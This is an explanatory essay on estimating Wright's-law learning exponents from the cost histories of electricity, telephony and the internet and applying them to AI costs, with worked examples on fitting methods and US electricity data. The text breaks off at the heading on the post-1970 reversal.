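# Estimating a learning exponent from electricity, telephony and the internet, and applying it to AI costs

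## What the learning exponent measures

A learning exponent measures how fast the unit cost of a technology falls as people make and install more of it. It is based on Wright's law, under which unit cost falls as a power of cumulative production, so each doubling of cumulative production lowers unit cost by the same percentage. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, published this pattern for aircraft in 1936. Engineers and economists have estimated learning exponents for aircraft, solar panels and dozens of other products, and forecasters use them to project future costs from assumptions about future output.

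Artificial intelligence has only a short cost record, so a forecaster might hope to estimate the learning exponent from the longer records of electricity, telephony and the internet, and apply it to AI. The same formula can give quite different exponents depending on which cost and which running total are used, so it helps to define both before asking whether the estimate applies to AI.

### From exponent to learning rate

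In symbols, Wright's law is

C = C₀ (X/X₀)^(−α)

C is the cost of one unit, adjusted for inflation. X is cumulative deployment, the total produced or installed to date, in a stated unit such as kilowatt-hours, telephone lines or chip computing power. C₀ and X₀ are the values of C and X at a chosen starting date. The learning exponent, α, is an elasticity, so when X rises by 1%, C falls by roughly α%. In logarithms, the relationship is ln C = ln C₀ − α ln(X/X₀), which is a straight line of slope −α on a chart with two logarithmic axes.

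Most people find the exponent α easier to think about as a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls when cumulative deployment doubles. If X = 2X₀, then C = C₀ · 2^(−α), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−α). This rate doesn't depend on X₀, so under Wright's law, going from the fourth unit to the eighth lowers cost by the same percentage as going from the four-millionth to the eight-millionth.

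| α | Learning rate (fall per doubling) | Cost remaining after 100-fold growth | Growth needed to halve cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 63% | 1,024-fold |
| 0.2 | 13% | 40% | 32-fold |
| 0.32 | 20% | 23% | 9-fold |
| 0.5 | 29% | 10% | 4-fold |
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 2-fold |

The row for 0.32 corresponds to the old rule of thumb from aircraft manufacture. Hirschmann (1964) wrote in *Profit from the Learning Curve* that the eighth plane takes only 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth only 80% as much as the fiftieth. Hirschmann called this an 80% curve, after the share of labour that remains, so its learning rate is 20%.

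Papers also differ in the sign they give the exponent b, but both conventions describe the same curve. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses a negative b and a learning rate of 1 − 2^b, while *Market Integration Pathways for Enhanced Geothermal Systems in Europe* (2025) uses a positive b and a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−b).

Any two points on a cost record are enough for a rough estimate of α. Suppose unit cost falls by 80% while cumulative output grows 100-fold. Cost has fallen by a factor of 5, so α = ln 5 / ln 100 = 1.61 / 4.61 ≈ 0.35. The learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.35), or about 21.5%. As a check, a 100-fold increase is about 6.6 doublings, and a 21.5% fall at each doubling leaves unit cost at about a fifth of its starting level.

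It is easy to make a mistake when converting between the learning exponent and the learning rate. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* puts the learning rate for solar panels at about 20%, an average over several studies, and checks this against its own data. Between 1976 and 2019, the price of panels fell from $106.09 to $0.377 per watt, while cumulative capacity rose from 0.3 to 578,553 megawatts. The article derives a learning rate of 19.3% from these figures, but the correct rate is 24%, with α ≈ 0.39. It calculates that the price before each doubling was 31% higher than the price after it, then mistakenly uses 0.31 as the exponent. The error grows with each doubling, and at a learning rate of 19.3%, panels would have cost about $1.20 per watt in 2019, three times the actual price.

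The terms may also confuse readers who come from AI. In machine learning, "learning rate" usually means the step size in training a neural network, which has nothing to do with cost. "Learning curve" has another meaning there too. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, traces the term from memory experiments in the 1880s through Wright's work on aircraft to the scaling laws of neural networks, in which a model's error falls as a power of its data, its size or its computing budget. Novikov treats all of these as one family, and the curves do have similar shapes. But a scaling exponent relates error to resources, while α relates cost to cumulative deployment, so neither can be calculated from the other.

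### What Wright found

Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation and wanted to know what an aeroplane would cost if a factory built many of them. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of wartime bomber production, describes Wright's original charts, which plotted cost, and components of cost such as labour, against each plane's number in the production sequence. The points fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales. The evidence was thin by later standards, with fewer than 150 planes in one case and fewer than 40 in another.

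Wright gave several reasons for the decline. Workers became more proficient, and fewer design changes interrupted them. The cost of setting up machines and fixtures was spread over more planes, and better tooling allowed the factory to use less-skilled labour. Only the gain in proficiency is learning in the everyday sense. Mishina points out that the list matches, almost item for item, Adam Smith's explanation of why a large pin factory outproduces a small one, which is an argument about scale. Thompson (2012) writes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve, and that the idea had been part of military procurement for at least a decade before Wright's paper.

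"Learning exponent" is a conventional name for the slope α, but the name doesn't explain what produces the slope. Practice, scale, better materials and outside research can all contribute to α, and a fitted line cannot show whether deployment causes any of the decline in cost.

### Cost and price

Wright's law describes what a producer spends to make a unit, but most of the data people fit it to are prices paid by buyers. People began using prices in place of costs early on. Michel Baudin's *Learning or experience curves* (2011) recounts how Bruce Henderson, of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), extended Wright's curve from labour to all costs and called it the "experience curve". BCG's *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* says the evidence for the new concept came from semiconductors, whose varied growth rates the firm could compare with their rates of price decline.

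The B-17 bomber that Mishina studied is a good test of how far labour hours and price can diverge, because one company built nearly all of the planes in question in one plant for one customer. Boeing delivered its first five production B-17s in September 1941, and they took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316 hours, a fall of almost 90%. Mishina's simplest regression of labour hours on cumulative output gives an exponent of 0.472, or a 27.9% fall in hours per doubling of cumulative output. Over roughly the same production run, the price the government paid fell by only 40%, from $242,200 to $144,824. Over the 6,847 planes of the production version, that fall implies an exponent of about 0.06 and a learning rate of about 4%.

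Both numbers are correct, but they measure different quantities. Materials make up most of the total cost of an aircraft, so even a very large fall in labour hours reduces the total much less. The plane also improved a good deal between the first delivery and the last, and the price included those improvements. Anyone who used "the B-17 exponent" without checking which quantity it described could be wrong by a factor of eight.

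Changes in profit margins can also make the price exponent differ from the cost exponent. Price is cost multiplied by a markup, so the two have the same α when the markup stays constant. If competition reduces the markup, price falls faster than cost for a while. In the worked example, cost fell fivefold over a 100-fold increase in output. If the seller charged twice the cost at the start and 1.25 times the cost at the end, the price fell eightfold. An analyst with only price data would report α ≈ 0.45 and a learning rate of 27%, although the true cost exponent is 0.35. When a seller gains market power and keeps the savings, price data understate the cost exponent instead.

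This problem is acute in AI data. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, and states that the index describes list prices. A list price can be above or below the provider's cost, so a fall in the index is good evidence that customers face lower prices but weaker evidence that models cost less to run.

### Running totals, annual sales and the calendar

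The X in Wright's law is cumulative output, which grows even when annual output is constant. If a factory makes 1,000 machines every year, its cumulative output doubles between the end of year 1 and the end of year 2, again by the end of year 4, and again by the end of year 8. With α = 0.32, unit cost at the end of year 8 is about half what it was at the end of year 1. If cost depended only on annual output, as in a pure economies-of-scale account, it would not fall.

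*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives two reasons why cumulative production might be the right variable. The usual one is that it stands in for experience, which leads to improvements. A less familiar one is that it indicates how much profit there is to make, and the prospect of profit attracts the effort that lowers costs.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues made the most systematic comparison in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected annual data on 62 technologies, in series of 10 to 39 years, and tested rival formulas by hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to the data before a given year, forecasting the later years and scoring the error. A formula based on annual production did worse than Wright's law at short horizons, which suggests that cumulative production carries information that annual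 production lacks. The difference was small, though, and they concluded that economies of scale matter too. Their data could not cleanly separate the effect of scale from that of cumulative production, because annual production seldom fell much for any of the 62 technologies. They also accepted "price or cost" as the measure of progress, so their exponents mix two quantities that were very different in the case of the B-17.

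Only a running total belongs in the formula, so AI statistics need the same care. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped a running total of roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. It also reports that the computing capacity added each quarter, which is a flow, has doubled about every nine months since 2024. The two figures also use different units. Because a new chip does far more computation than an old one, counting computing power instead of chips changes the number of doublings and hence α.

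Moore's law is the main alternative to Wright's law. It originally described the number of transistors on a chip. In the general form that Nagy and colleagues tested, the cost of any technology falls by a constant percentage each year: C = B · e^(−mt), where t is time in years, m is the annual rate of decline and B is the initial cost. The formula does not include production, so cost would keep falling even if every factory closed for a decade, whereas under Wright's law it would stay the same.

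The two laws give different forecasts when growth speeds up, and the difference is large for a technology whose deployment is growing as quickly as AI's. Suppose the 80% fall in the worked example took 20 years, which is about 8% a year, and the next 100-fold increase in cumulative output takes only five. In those five years, cost falls by another 80% under Wright's law but by only 33% under Moore's law.

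Past data do little to distinguish Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, from Moore's law, which relates cost to time. Wright's law gave the best forecasts in the hindcasting test, but Moore's law was close behind, probably because cumulative production in most of the 62 cases grew roughly exponentially. Under steady exponential growth, each law implies the other.

### Why borrow from electricity, telephony and the internet

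The first reason to use these three precedents is that their records are long. Public power stations date from the 1880s, telephone exchanges from the 1870s, and the commercial internet from about three decades ago. An exponent can be estimated more precisely when the data contain more doublings, and a long record usually contains many. By contrast, Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time describes a period of two years, in which quarterly additions doubled fewer than three times.

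Electricity, telephony and the internet also spread into nearly every household and industry, as AI may, and needed heavy investment in networks or plant before most of the revenue arrived. According to the economics newsletter Apricitas, American AI investment is already a far larger share of the economy than investment in the electricity or broadband buildouts was at its peak.

Investors have compared the falling cost of AI with that of earlier technologies, but they measure the fall over time, as Moore's law does. A 2025 slide deck from the investment firm BOND compares the cost of ChatGPT with those of electric power and computer memory, by years since the first available data. The venture capital firm a16z reports that the price of a language model of fixed performance falls tenfold each year, faster than the price of computing fell in the PC era or bandwidth in the dotcom boom. Calculating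 a learning exponent from these figures also requires the growth in cumulative deployment. A tenfold fall in one year means α = 1 if cumulative deployment grew tenfold in that year, and α = 0.5 if it grew a hundredfold.

No published study appears to fit α to electricity, telephony and the internet together and then apply the result to AI. There is no standard value of α, because the available estimates come from separate literatures that use different units and periods, and some track cost while others track price.

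Learning exponents from electricity, telephony and the internet give forecasters a starting range for estimating how much the unit cost of AI computing will fall as cumulative deployment grows. If deployment grows 100-fold, a unit will cost 40% of what it did at α = 0.2, but only 10% at α = 0.5. A borrowed exponent can't predict when either would happen, because that depends on how fast deployment grows. As more data on AI's own costs accumulates, it should replace the borrowed exponent.

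The borrowed range may also be too optimistic, since electricity, telephony and the internet are on the list because they succeeded. The economist William Nordhaus described this general problem with such data in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*: "History is written only about the victors." Our World in Data goes further and holds that most technologies do not follow Wright's law. Its examples are bicycles, fridges and coal power plants, the last of which weakens the case for taking an exponent from electricity.

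## Choosing the data and fitting the exponent

Estimating α requires data on unit cost and cumulative output, and most of the work goes into preparing them. The analyst chooses a unit of service, adjusts prices for inflation and changes in quality, and adds up everything produced so far, then fits the exponent and reports its uncertainty. Decisions about the data can change the estimate more than the choice of fitting method does, and a simple identity gives the size of the change.

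### Sahal's identity

Suppose that unit cost follows Moore's law, C = C₀e^(−mt), and cumulative deployment grows steadily at rate g, so that X = X₀e^(gt). The second equation gives t = ln(X/X₀)/g. Putting this value of t into the first equation gives

C = C₀ (X/X₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with α = m/g. The political scientist Devendra Sahal pointed out the connection in 1979, according to Scientific American. Anyone who knows the two growth rates can therefore estimate α without plotting a curve.

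Nagy and colleagues checked the identity on their 62 technologies by measuring m, g and the exponent separately, and the fitted exponents lay close to m/g. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues repeated the check on 51 technologies with a different fitting method in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). Six of those technologies appear below. The rates are logarithmic, so 0.121 for solar panels means a fall of about 11% a year.

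| Technology | Fall in cost, m | Growth of cumulative output, g | m/g | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isopropyl alcohol | 0.039 | 0.023 | 1.70 | 1.68 |
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.022 | 0.092 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

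The match is poorest for wind turbines, whose cumulative output grew very unevenly from year to year. Isopropyl alcohol has twice the α of transistors, although its cost fell by only 4% a year and theirs by 39%. A high α means only that cost fell quickly compared with the growth of output, and the output of isopropyl alcohol hardly grew.

The identity also explains why a good fit to Wright's law is weak evidence that deployment lowers cost. Any cost that falls exponentially follows a power law in any quantity that grows exponentially, even if the two are unrelated. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, which covers 28 technological domains, found that Sahal's equation also holds when patents or revenue replace cumulative production.

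Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the exponential trend continues. They note that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so deployment must slow before then. Under Wright's law and plausible deployment scenarios, their 2050 forecast rises to $12–15. They consider the choice between the two laws an open question.

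### Unit of service, inflation and quality

The unit should measure the same service at the start and end of the record. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe finding such units as a problem throughout technological forecasting. They treat electricity as a favourable case because its price per kilowatt-hour can be compared across decades and types of power station. But making electricity cleaner and safer has added to its cost without changing the kilowatt-hour. Price per unit is less suitable for television sets, which have improved so much that it doesn't measure the same product over time.

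The analyst also has to decide which costs to include. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen at all. An exponent for turbines would therefore exaggerate the progress of wind power as a whole. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, give a formula for such mixed costs:

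C = C₀[(1 − a) + a(X/X₀)^(−α)]

Here a is the share of the initial cost that falls with deployment. Suppose a is one half and the falling part has an α of 0.5. A 100-fold increase in deployment then lowers total cost by 45%, so the exponent for total cost is only 0.13. Over the next 100-fold increase the exponent is 0.02, because almost all the remaining cost is the part that doesn't fall. An exponent fitted to the early years of such a technology would make later forecasts far too optimistic.

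Removing inflation is simpler, but skipping it distorts the estimate of α just as much. If the price in current dollars falls by 2% a year, inflation is 3% and cumulative deployment grows by 20%, the uncorrected α is 2/20, or 0.10. The real price falls by 5% a year, so the correct α is 5/20, or 0.25. Lafond and colleagues corrected their solar prices with the US GDP deflator, which tracks prices across the whole economy.

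Adjusting for quality changes both the price and the cumulative quantity. Suppose the real price of a machine falls by 5% a year, the cumulative number of machines grows by 15%, and each new machine does 10% more work than the previous year's. Counting machines gives α = 5/15, or 0.33. But the price of a fixed amount of work falls by 15% a year, and the cumulative amount of work the machines can do grows by 25%, so measuring work gives α = 15/25, or 0.60. An analyst who adjusts the price but still counts machines gets α = 15/15, or 1.

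The correction takes a lot of data. Farmer and Lafond mention Robert Gordon's 1990 adjustments for durable goods, most of which use hedonic regression, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a product's price. They wanted to adjust their own series but found it would take too much work, and leaving out every questionable product would have left them with very little data. So most published comparisons of exponents mix series with stable units and series whose product changed.

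### Counting deployment in output or in dollars

Some records give deployment as output, such as kilowatt-hours or calculations, and others give it as money spent. The two measures yield different exponents for the same history. Let annual spending grow at rate s and output per dollar at rate h, both after inflation. Cost per unit of output is the inverse of output per dollar, so it falls at rate h, and h replaces m in Sahal's identity.

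Annual output is spending multiplied by output per dollar, so it grows at rate s + h. Under steady exponential growth, a running total grows at the same rate as its annual additions. Cumulative output therefore grows at s + h and cumulative spending at s, which gives

α (counted in output) = h/(s + h)

α (counted in dollars) = h/s

If spending grows by 20% a year and output per dollar by 30%, α is 0.6 when measured against cumulative output and 1.5 when measured against cumulative spending. Both give the same forecast if each is applied to its own measure of growth, but mixing them causes large errors. A tenfold increase in cumulative output lowers cost by a factor of 4 with the correct exponent of 0.6, while applying the dollar exponent to that increase would give a factor of 32. The conversion is α(output) = α(dollars)/(1 + α(dollars)).

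The output version also gives a check, because h/(s + h) is below 1 whenever spending is growing. An exponent above 1 means that the market is shrinking in value or something is wrong with the data. For isopropyl alcohol, price fell by 3.9% a year and annual output grew by 2.2%, so buyers spent less each year.

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* reached the same conclusion from data. The power-law exponent depended on whether effort was measured by production, revenue or patents, but the rate of improvement over time did not. It is therefore useful to record m and g as well as α, so that anyone who wants a different unit can recalculate the exponent. The choice of unit is especially important for AI because both spending and computing power per dollar have been growing quickly.

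### Whose output, and since when

An analyst also has to decide what to include in a running total. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) examine this problem in *The structure of technological learning* for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Chinese and Western factories both make the two main designs, alkaline and proton exchange membrane, so the analyst could keep one total or four. One total is right if every factory learns from every other, but if trade barriers and different materials stop knowledge from spreading between the groups, each group has its own learning curve and needs its own total.

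The choice between a single world curve and separate regional curves matters most when growth is uneven. Suppose world output doubles and all the growth takes place in China. With a learning rate of 20%, a single world curve predicts a 20% fall in the cost of Western machines, while a separate Western curve predicts almost none. Atouife and Jenkins conclude that several structures are defensible but lead to widely different cost paths. Baumgärtner and Farmer use one global curve for solar panels but separate ones for Chinese and Western wind turbines, because Chinese turbines now cost about a third as much as Western ones.

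Missing early output is a more common problem, because cost records often begin years after production did. Suppose unit cost halves while recorded cumulative output rises from 1 to 16, giving α = ln 2/ln 16 = 0.25. If 4 earlier units are missing from the record, the true total rose from 5 to 20, and α = ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5. Including them raises the estimated learning rate from 16% to 29%.

Leaving out early output always makes growth look too fast and α too low, but the error shrinks as output accumulates. If the same technology continues until the recorded total is 256, the true total is 260. Between 16 and 256 recorded units, the apparent α is 0.46, close to the true value of 0.5. An analyst looking at the whole record would see the apparent α rise from 0.25 to 0.46 and learning seem to speed up, even though the true α had not changed.

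When no early figures exist, Lafond and colleagues estimate them by assuming that output had always grown at the rate seen in the record. If the first recorded year has output Q and the annual growth rate is g, all the earlier years add up to

Q/(1+g) + Q/(1+g)² + … = Q/g

If first-year output is 10 units, the estimate of earlier output is 40 units at 25% growth and 400 units at 2.5% growth. The correction is small for fast-growing products (less than a megawatt for solar panels) and very large for slow-growing ones. Lafond and colleagues say the correction explains why products like milk have such large exponents in their data, and they describe the method as largely untested. For a technology with a long history and slow recent growth, the assumption about the missing years may largely determine α.

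Starting the data too early can also distort the fit. Ouassou and colleagues note that learning curves apply only to technologies already on the market, and that costs may rise before then. The slope can also change later. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of launching payloads into orbit, found a break around 2010, after which cost fell faster with each doubling of cumulative payload. Fitting a single line to the whole record would miss this change, but fitting one to only the recent years uses fewer observations.

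### Three ways to fit the line

Three common estimators can be compared on a small invented record, in which output grows eightfold and cost halves.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative output | 100 | 150 | 220 | 330 | 500 | 800 |
| Unit cost | 100 | 94 | 85 | 64 | 52 | 50 |

The two-endpoint method uses only the first and last years, which here give α = ln(100/50)/ln(800/100) = 0.33. It is quick and easy to check, and for many old technologies data survive for only two dates. But because it ignores the years in between, a single odd year at either end distorts the result. If a shortage had raised the final cost from 50 to 60, α would have been 0.25. The method also gives no measure of uncertainty.

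A regression on levels draws the best-fitting straight line through all six points on logarithmic axes:

ln Cₜ = k − α ln Xₜ + eₜ

Here k is a constant and eₜ is the error in year t. The least-squares estimates of k and α minimise the sum of the squared errors. Most published learning curves are fitted this way, and Nagy and colleagues used the same method.

A regression on first differences compares yearly changes instead. Let xₜ be the change in ln X from one year to the next and yₜ the change in ln C. The model is yₜ = −αxₜ + ηₜ, where ηₜ is that year's shock, and the estimate is

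α = −Σ(xₜyₜ)/Σ(xₜ²)

The line has no constant, so predicted cost does not change in a year when cumulative output does not grow. Adding a constant would allow a separate time trend, which matters for deciding whether deployment caused the decline in cost. If output grows at the same rate every year, the formula reduces to the two-endpoint estimate, m/g.

| Estimator | α | Standard error | 95% interval for α | Learning rate |
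|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two endpoints | 0.33 | none | none | 21% |
| Levels | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.51 | 23% |
| First differences | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.65 | 20% |

The three estimates of α are fairly close, but their uncertainty differs widely. When α is estimated on levels, the learning rate seems to lie between 16% and 30%. When it is estimated on first differences, the same six years are compatible with anything from almost no learning to a learning rate of 36%.

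### Why a levels fit looks too certain

The two regressions make different assumptions about what happens after cost departs from the trend. Suppose a factory finds a cheaper process and its cost drops 10% below the trend. The levels regression treats the drop as a one-off error and predicts that cost will return to the trend next year. The first-differences regression treats the drop as permanent, so later changes start from the new, lower cost. This is more realistic for a better process, because improvements like this are rarely lost, but the levels assumption is better when the drop is a mistake in the records.

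If shocks persist, neighbouring points on a levels chart are not independent. One lucky year can put the next five points below the line. The usual formula for the standard error assumes the points are independent, so it gives too small a figure, and the understatement grows as the record gets longer. When output grows steadily and every shock is permanent, the standard error is about five times too small with 20 annual observations and between seven and eight times too small with 40.

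With 20 observations and permanent shocks, the true standard error of the levels estimate of α is only about 7% larger than that of the first-differences estimate. If the errors are all independent measurement errors, the levels regression is the better method, and the two-endpoint estimate has about twice its standard error. Published exponents from levels regressions are therefore still usable, but their narrow error bands and high R² values (the share of variation that the line accounts for) deserve little trust. In the invented record, R² is 0.95.

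Regressing one trending series on another usually gives a high R² even when the two are unrelated, which statisticians call spurious regression. Lafond and colleagues found a common warning sign of it in about half of their 51 technologies: the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is low when errors persist from year to year, was smaller than R². In further tests, they generally found no evidence that cost and cumulative output stay close to a fixed line in the long run. These tests are unreliable on short series, so they treat the results as suggestive, but they chose first differences for their forecasts.

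First differences give more realistic error bands, but they still don't reveal much about whether faster growth brings faster cost decline. Cumulative output usually grows so smoothly that its growth rate varies little from year to year, as Lafond and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

Cumulative output grows smoothly because a good or bad year changes annual output a lot but the running total only a little. By their formula, if annual output grows by 10% a year on average and its growth rate typically varies by 20 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative output varies by only about 4.5 points. An estimate of α is more precise when the growth of cumulative output varies a lot, so data that include wars, slumps and sudden booms are valuable.

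### How forecast errors grow

Hindcasting measures how well a line predicts, not just how well it fits past data, which is what standard errors describe. Nagy and colleagues hindcast with six formulas: Wright's law, Moore's law, the formula based on annual output, Wright's law with a one-year lag, and two formulas with two explanatory variables each. The formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it, which is a warning against adding variables when the record is short.

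The other five formulas produced 37,745 forecast errors. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted cost, and found that the square root of its size grew roughly in a straight line with the forecasting horizon. The line started between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the formula, and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. This means a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. The technologies differed from one another about ten times as much as the formulas did, so a forecast's accuracy depends more on the technology than on which of the five formulas the analyst picks.

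Part of the error was there from the start, because a levels regression forecasts from the fitted line rather than the latest cost. Their solar forecast, for example, dropped sharply in its first year because recent prices had been above the line. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts starting from the latest observation were more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

Lafond and colleagues applied that approach to Wright's law and derived how large the errors should be. If cumulative output grows steadily, the variance of the error in log cost is

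σ²(τ + τ²/m)

σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is now the number of yearly changes used to estimate α. The τ inside the brackets represents future shocks, which would accumulate even if α were known exactly. The τ²/m represents the error in α, whose effect grows the further ahead the forecast goes. For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the brackets contain 10 + 100/5 = 30. For a twenty-year forecast from 40 changes, they contain 20 + 400/40, also 30, so the longer record allows a forecast twice as far ahead with the same uncertainty.

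To test the formula, they fitted α to six years of data at a time, forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared the errors with those the theory predicts. Once they allowed for shocks that carry over into the next year, which raises the predicted variance by about 37%, the errors were about as large as expected. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, and the two usually missed in the same direction.

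Their figures for solar panels, with 40 yearly changes and a yearly shock of about 14.5%, give the following ranges around the central forecast.

| Years ahead | 95% range for cost, relative to the central forecast |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 to 2.2 times |
| 10 | 0.31 to 3.2 times |
| 20 | 0.16 to 6.2 times |

Solar panels have one of the best data records of any technology, so a forecast from a shorter or noisier record should have a wider range. Even these ranges assume that the forecaster knows future deployment, because Lafond and colleagues gave each hindcast the cumulative output that actually followed. A real forecaster has to guess it. They also found that the part of the variance due to error in α grows with the square of future growth. If deployment grows twice as fast in the future as it did in the record, that part is four times as large as it would be if growth continued at the same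 rate.

Forecasters often run several scenarios when future deployment is unknown. *From Sputnik to Starship* assumes in its central case that payload grows by 13.3% a year, the average for 2010 to 2025, and projects that the cost of launching a kilogram will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. It then repeats the calculation with the average growth rates of the last 10 years and the last 30.

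The standard error also excludes the uncertainty from decisions about units, boundaries and missing output, any of which can double α. Ouassou and colleagues found that the uncertainty in a published learning rate is often as large as the rate itself, even for technologies with many studies. Atouife and Jenkins recommend checking whether the conclusion holds across several versions of the model. For an old technology with an incomplete record, this means calculating α with and without the estimated early output, and in each plausible unit, and reporting the range.

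## Estimating the exponent for electricity generation

Electricity is well suited to estimating α over a long period because its unit has stayed the same since 1902, when national figures for the United States begin. These figures cover about seventy years in which power became far cheaper and several decades in which it didn't, so the estimate depends heavily on which years the analyst includes.

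### Costs, prices and cumulative kilowatt-hours

The longest cost series is for coal, which has supplied about half of American electricity for most of the industry's history. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, James McNerney, Doyne Farmer and Jessika Trancik reconstructed the average cost of coal-fired generation from 1882 to 2006. The cost fell by 27.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 90%, between 1902 and 1970, then rose by 1.8 cents, or 57%, by 2006. These changes imply costs of about 30.3 cents in 1902, 3.1 in 1970 and 4.9 in 2006, all in 2006 dollars. They found no independent record of coal-fired costs to check their series against, but it was close to the average cost and price of electricity from all sources.

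Retail prices also include the cost of delivering power to customers. In 2019 dollars, the average American price was $4.79 per kilowatt-hour in 1902, 32 cents in 1950 and 10 cents in 2000, according to a column by the energy researcher Vaclav Smil reprinted on the blog Eponymous Pickle (2020). The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) table *Average Retail Prices of Electricity, 1960-2011* has annual figures for each type of customer.

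Smil's figures probably don't all describe the same customers. EIA's average price for all customers in 1960 is about 12 cents in 2019 dollars. If Smil's 32 cents for 1950 were also an average for all customers, the price would have fallen by more than 60% in ten years, compared with 28% in the next ten. The figures for 1902 and 1950 look like household prices, which were higher, while the figure for 2000 matches EIA's average for all customers. Comparing 1902 with 1950 is therefore safer than comparing either with 2000.

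The Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy* records annual use of 6 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 and 1,642 billion in 1970, with a figure for every year from 1920 but only four before that. If use grew steadily between the years with figures, cumulative output from 1902 reached 24.4 trillion kilowatt-hours by the end of 1970. *U.S. Electricity Production and Prices*, by the energy research group EPRINC, puts annual production at 2.3 trillion in 1981 and 3.76 trillion in 2002, with growth of 0.5% a year afterwards. Filling the gaps in the same way brings the cumulative total to about 144 trillion by the end of 2011.

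The census figures leave out the electricity that power companies generated in the twenty years before 1902. Electricity use grew by 18.8% a year from 1902 to 1907. If it had always grown that quickly, output before 1902 would total about 32 billion kilowatt-hours, five times the output in 1902. Including this earlier output reduces the growth in cumulative output between 1902 and 1970 from about 4,040-fold to 640-fold. The estimates below that start in 1902 are therefore ranges. The lower α is calculated with no earlier output, and the higher α with 32 billion kilowatt-hours.

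| Series | Years | Cents per kWh | Growth in cumulative kWh | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal generating cost (2006 dollars) | 1902–1970 | 30.3 to 3.1 | 640- to 4,040-fold | 0.27 to 0.35 |
| Household price (2019 dollars) | 1902–1950 | 479 to 32 | 149- to 939-fold | 0.40 to 0.54 |
| Price for all customers (2005 dollars) | 1960–1970 | 9.7 to 7.0 | 2.0-fold | 0.46 |
| Price for all customers (2005 dollars) | 1970–1982 | 7.0 to 11.0 | 2.0-fold | −0.66 |
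| Price for all customers (2005 dollars) | 1970–2011 | 7.0 to 8.8 | 5.9-fold | −0.13 |
| Coal generating cost (2006 dollars) | 1970–2006 | 3.1 to 4.9 | 5.1-fold | −0.28 |
| Coal generating cost (2006 dollars) | 1902–2006 | 30.3 to 4.9 | 3,270- to 20,650-fold | 0.18 to 0.23 |

Each estimate uses only the two endpoints of its period. The coal rows use total kilowatt-hours because coal's share stayed near one half, so coal-fired output grew by roughly the same factor as the total.

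### The decades of decline

The exponent is higher for price than for generating cost. In 1902 the household price was about twelve times the cost of coal-fired generation, after adjusting for the different base years. By 1970 the average price for all customers was a little over twice the generating cost. Part of the fall in this ratio comes from comparing households with all customers, but delivery probably became cheaper too. A wire to a house costs much the same whether the house has one lamp or a full set of appliances, so the wire's cost per kilowatt-hour falls as the household uses more electricity.

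An older published estimate agrees with the price figures. *Learning Rates for Energy Technologies* (McDonald and Schrattenholzer, 2001) lists J. C. Fisher's estimate, from a 1974 book on energy, that the price of American electricity fell by 25% for each doubling of cumulative kilowatt-hours between 1926 and 1970. This is an α of 0.42. Cumulative output grew 26-fold over those years, or 4.7 doublings, so Fisher's rate implies that the price fell by about three-quarters. The missing data on output before 1902 hardly affect this estimate, because that output was only about 3% of the cumulative total by 1926.

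Power Magazine cites an Economist figure that real electricity prices fell by an average of 6% a year from 1890 to 1920. Electricity use grew by about 13% a year from 1902 to 1920. As a rougher check for these early years, Sahal's identity gives an α of about 0.5, although the two periods only partly overlap.

Annual figures for both price and output are available from 1960 onwards, so we can calculate an error band. A regression on first differences for 1960 to 1970 gives an α of 0.46 with a standard error of 0.14. The 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.78, which corresponds to a learning rate between 10% and 42%. Some of this uncertainty comes from rounding. EIA reports early prices to the nearest tenth of a cent, so a drop from 1.7 to 1.6 cents looks like a 6% fall even if the true change was much smaller.

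### The reversal after 1970

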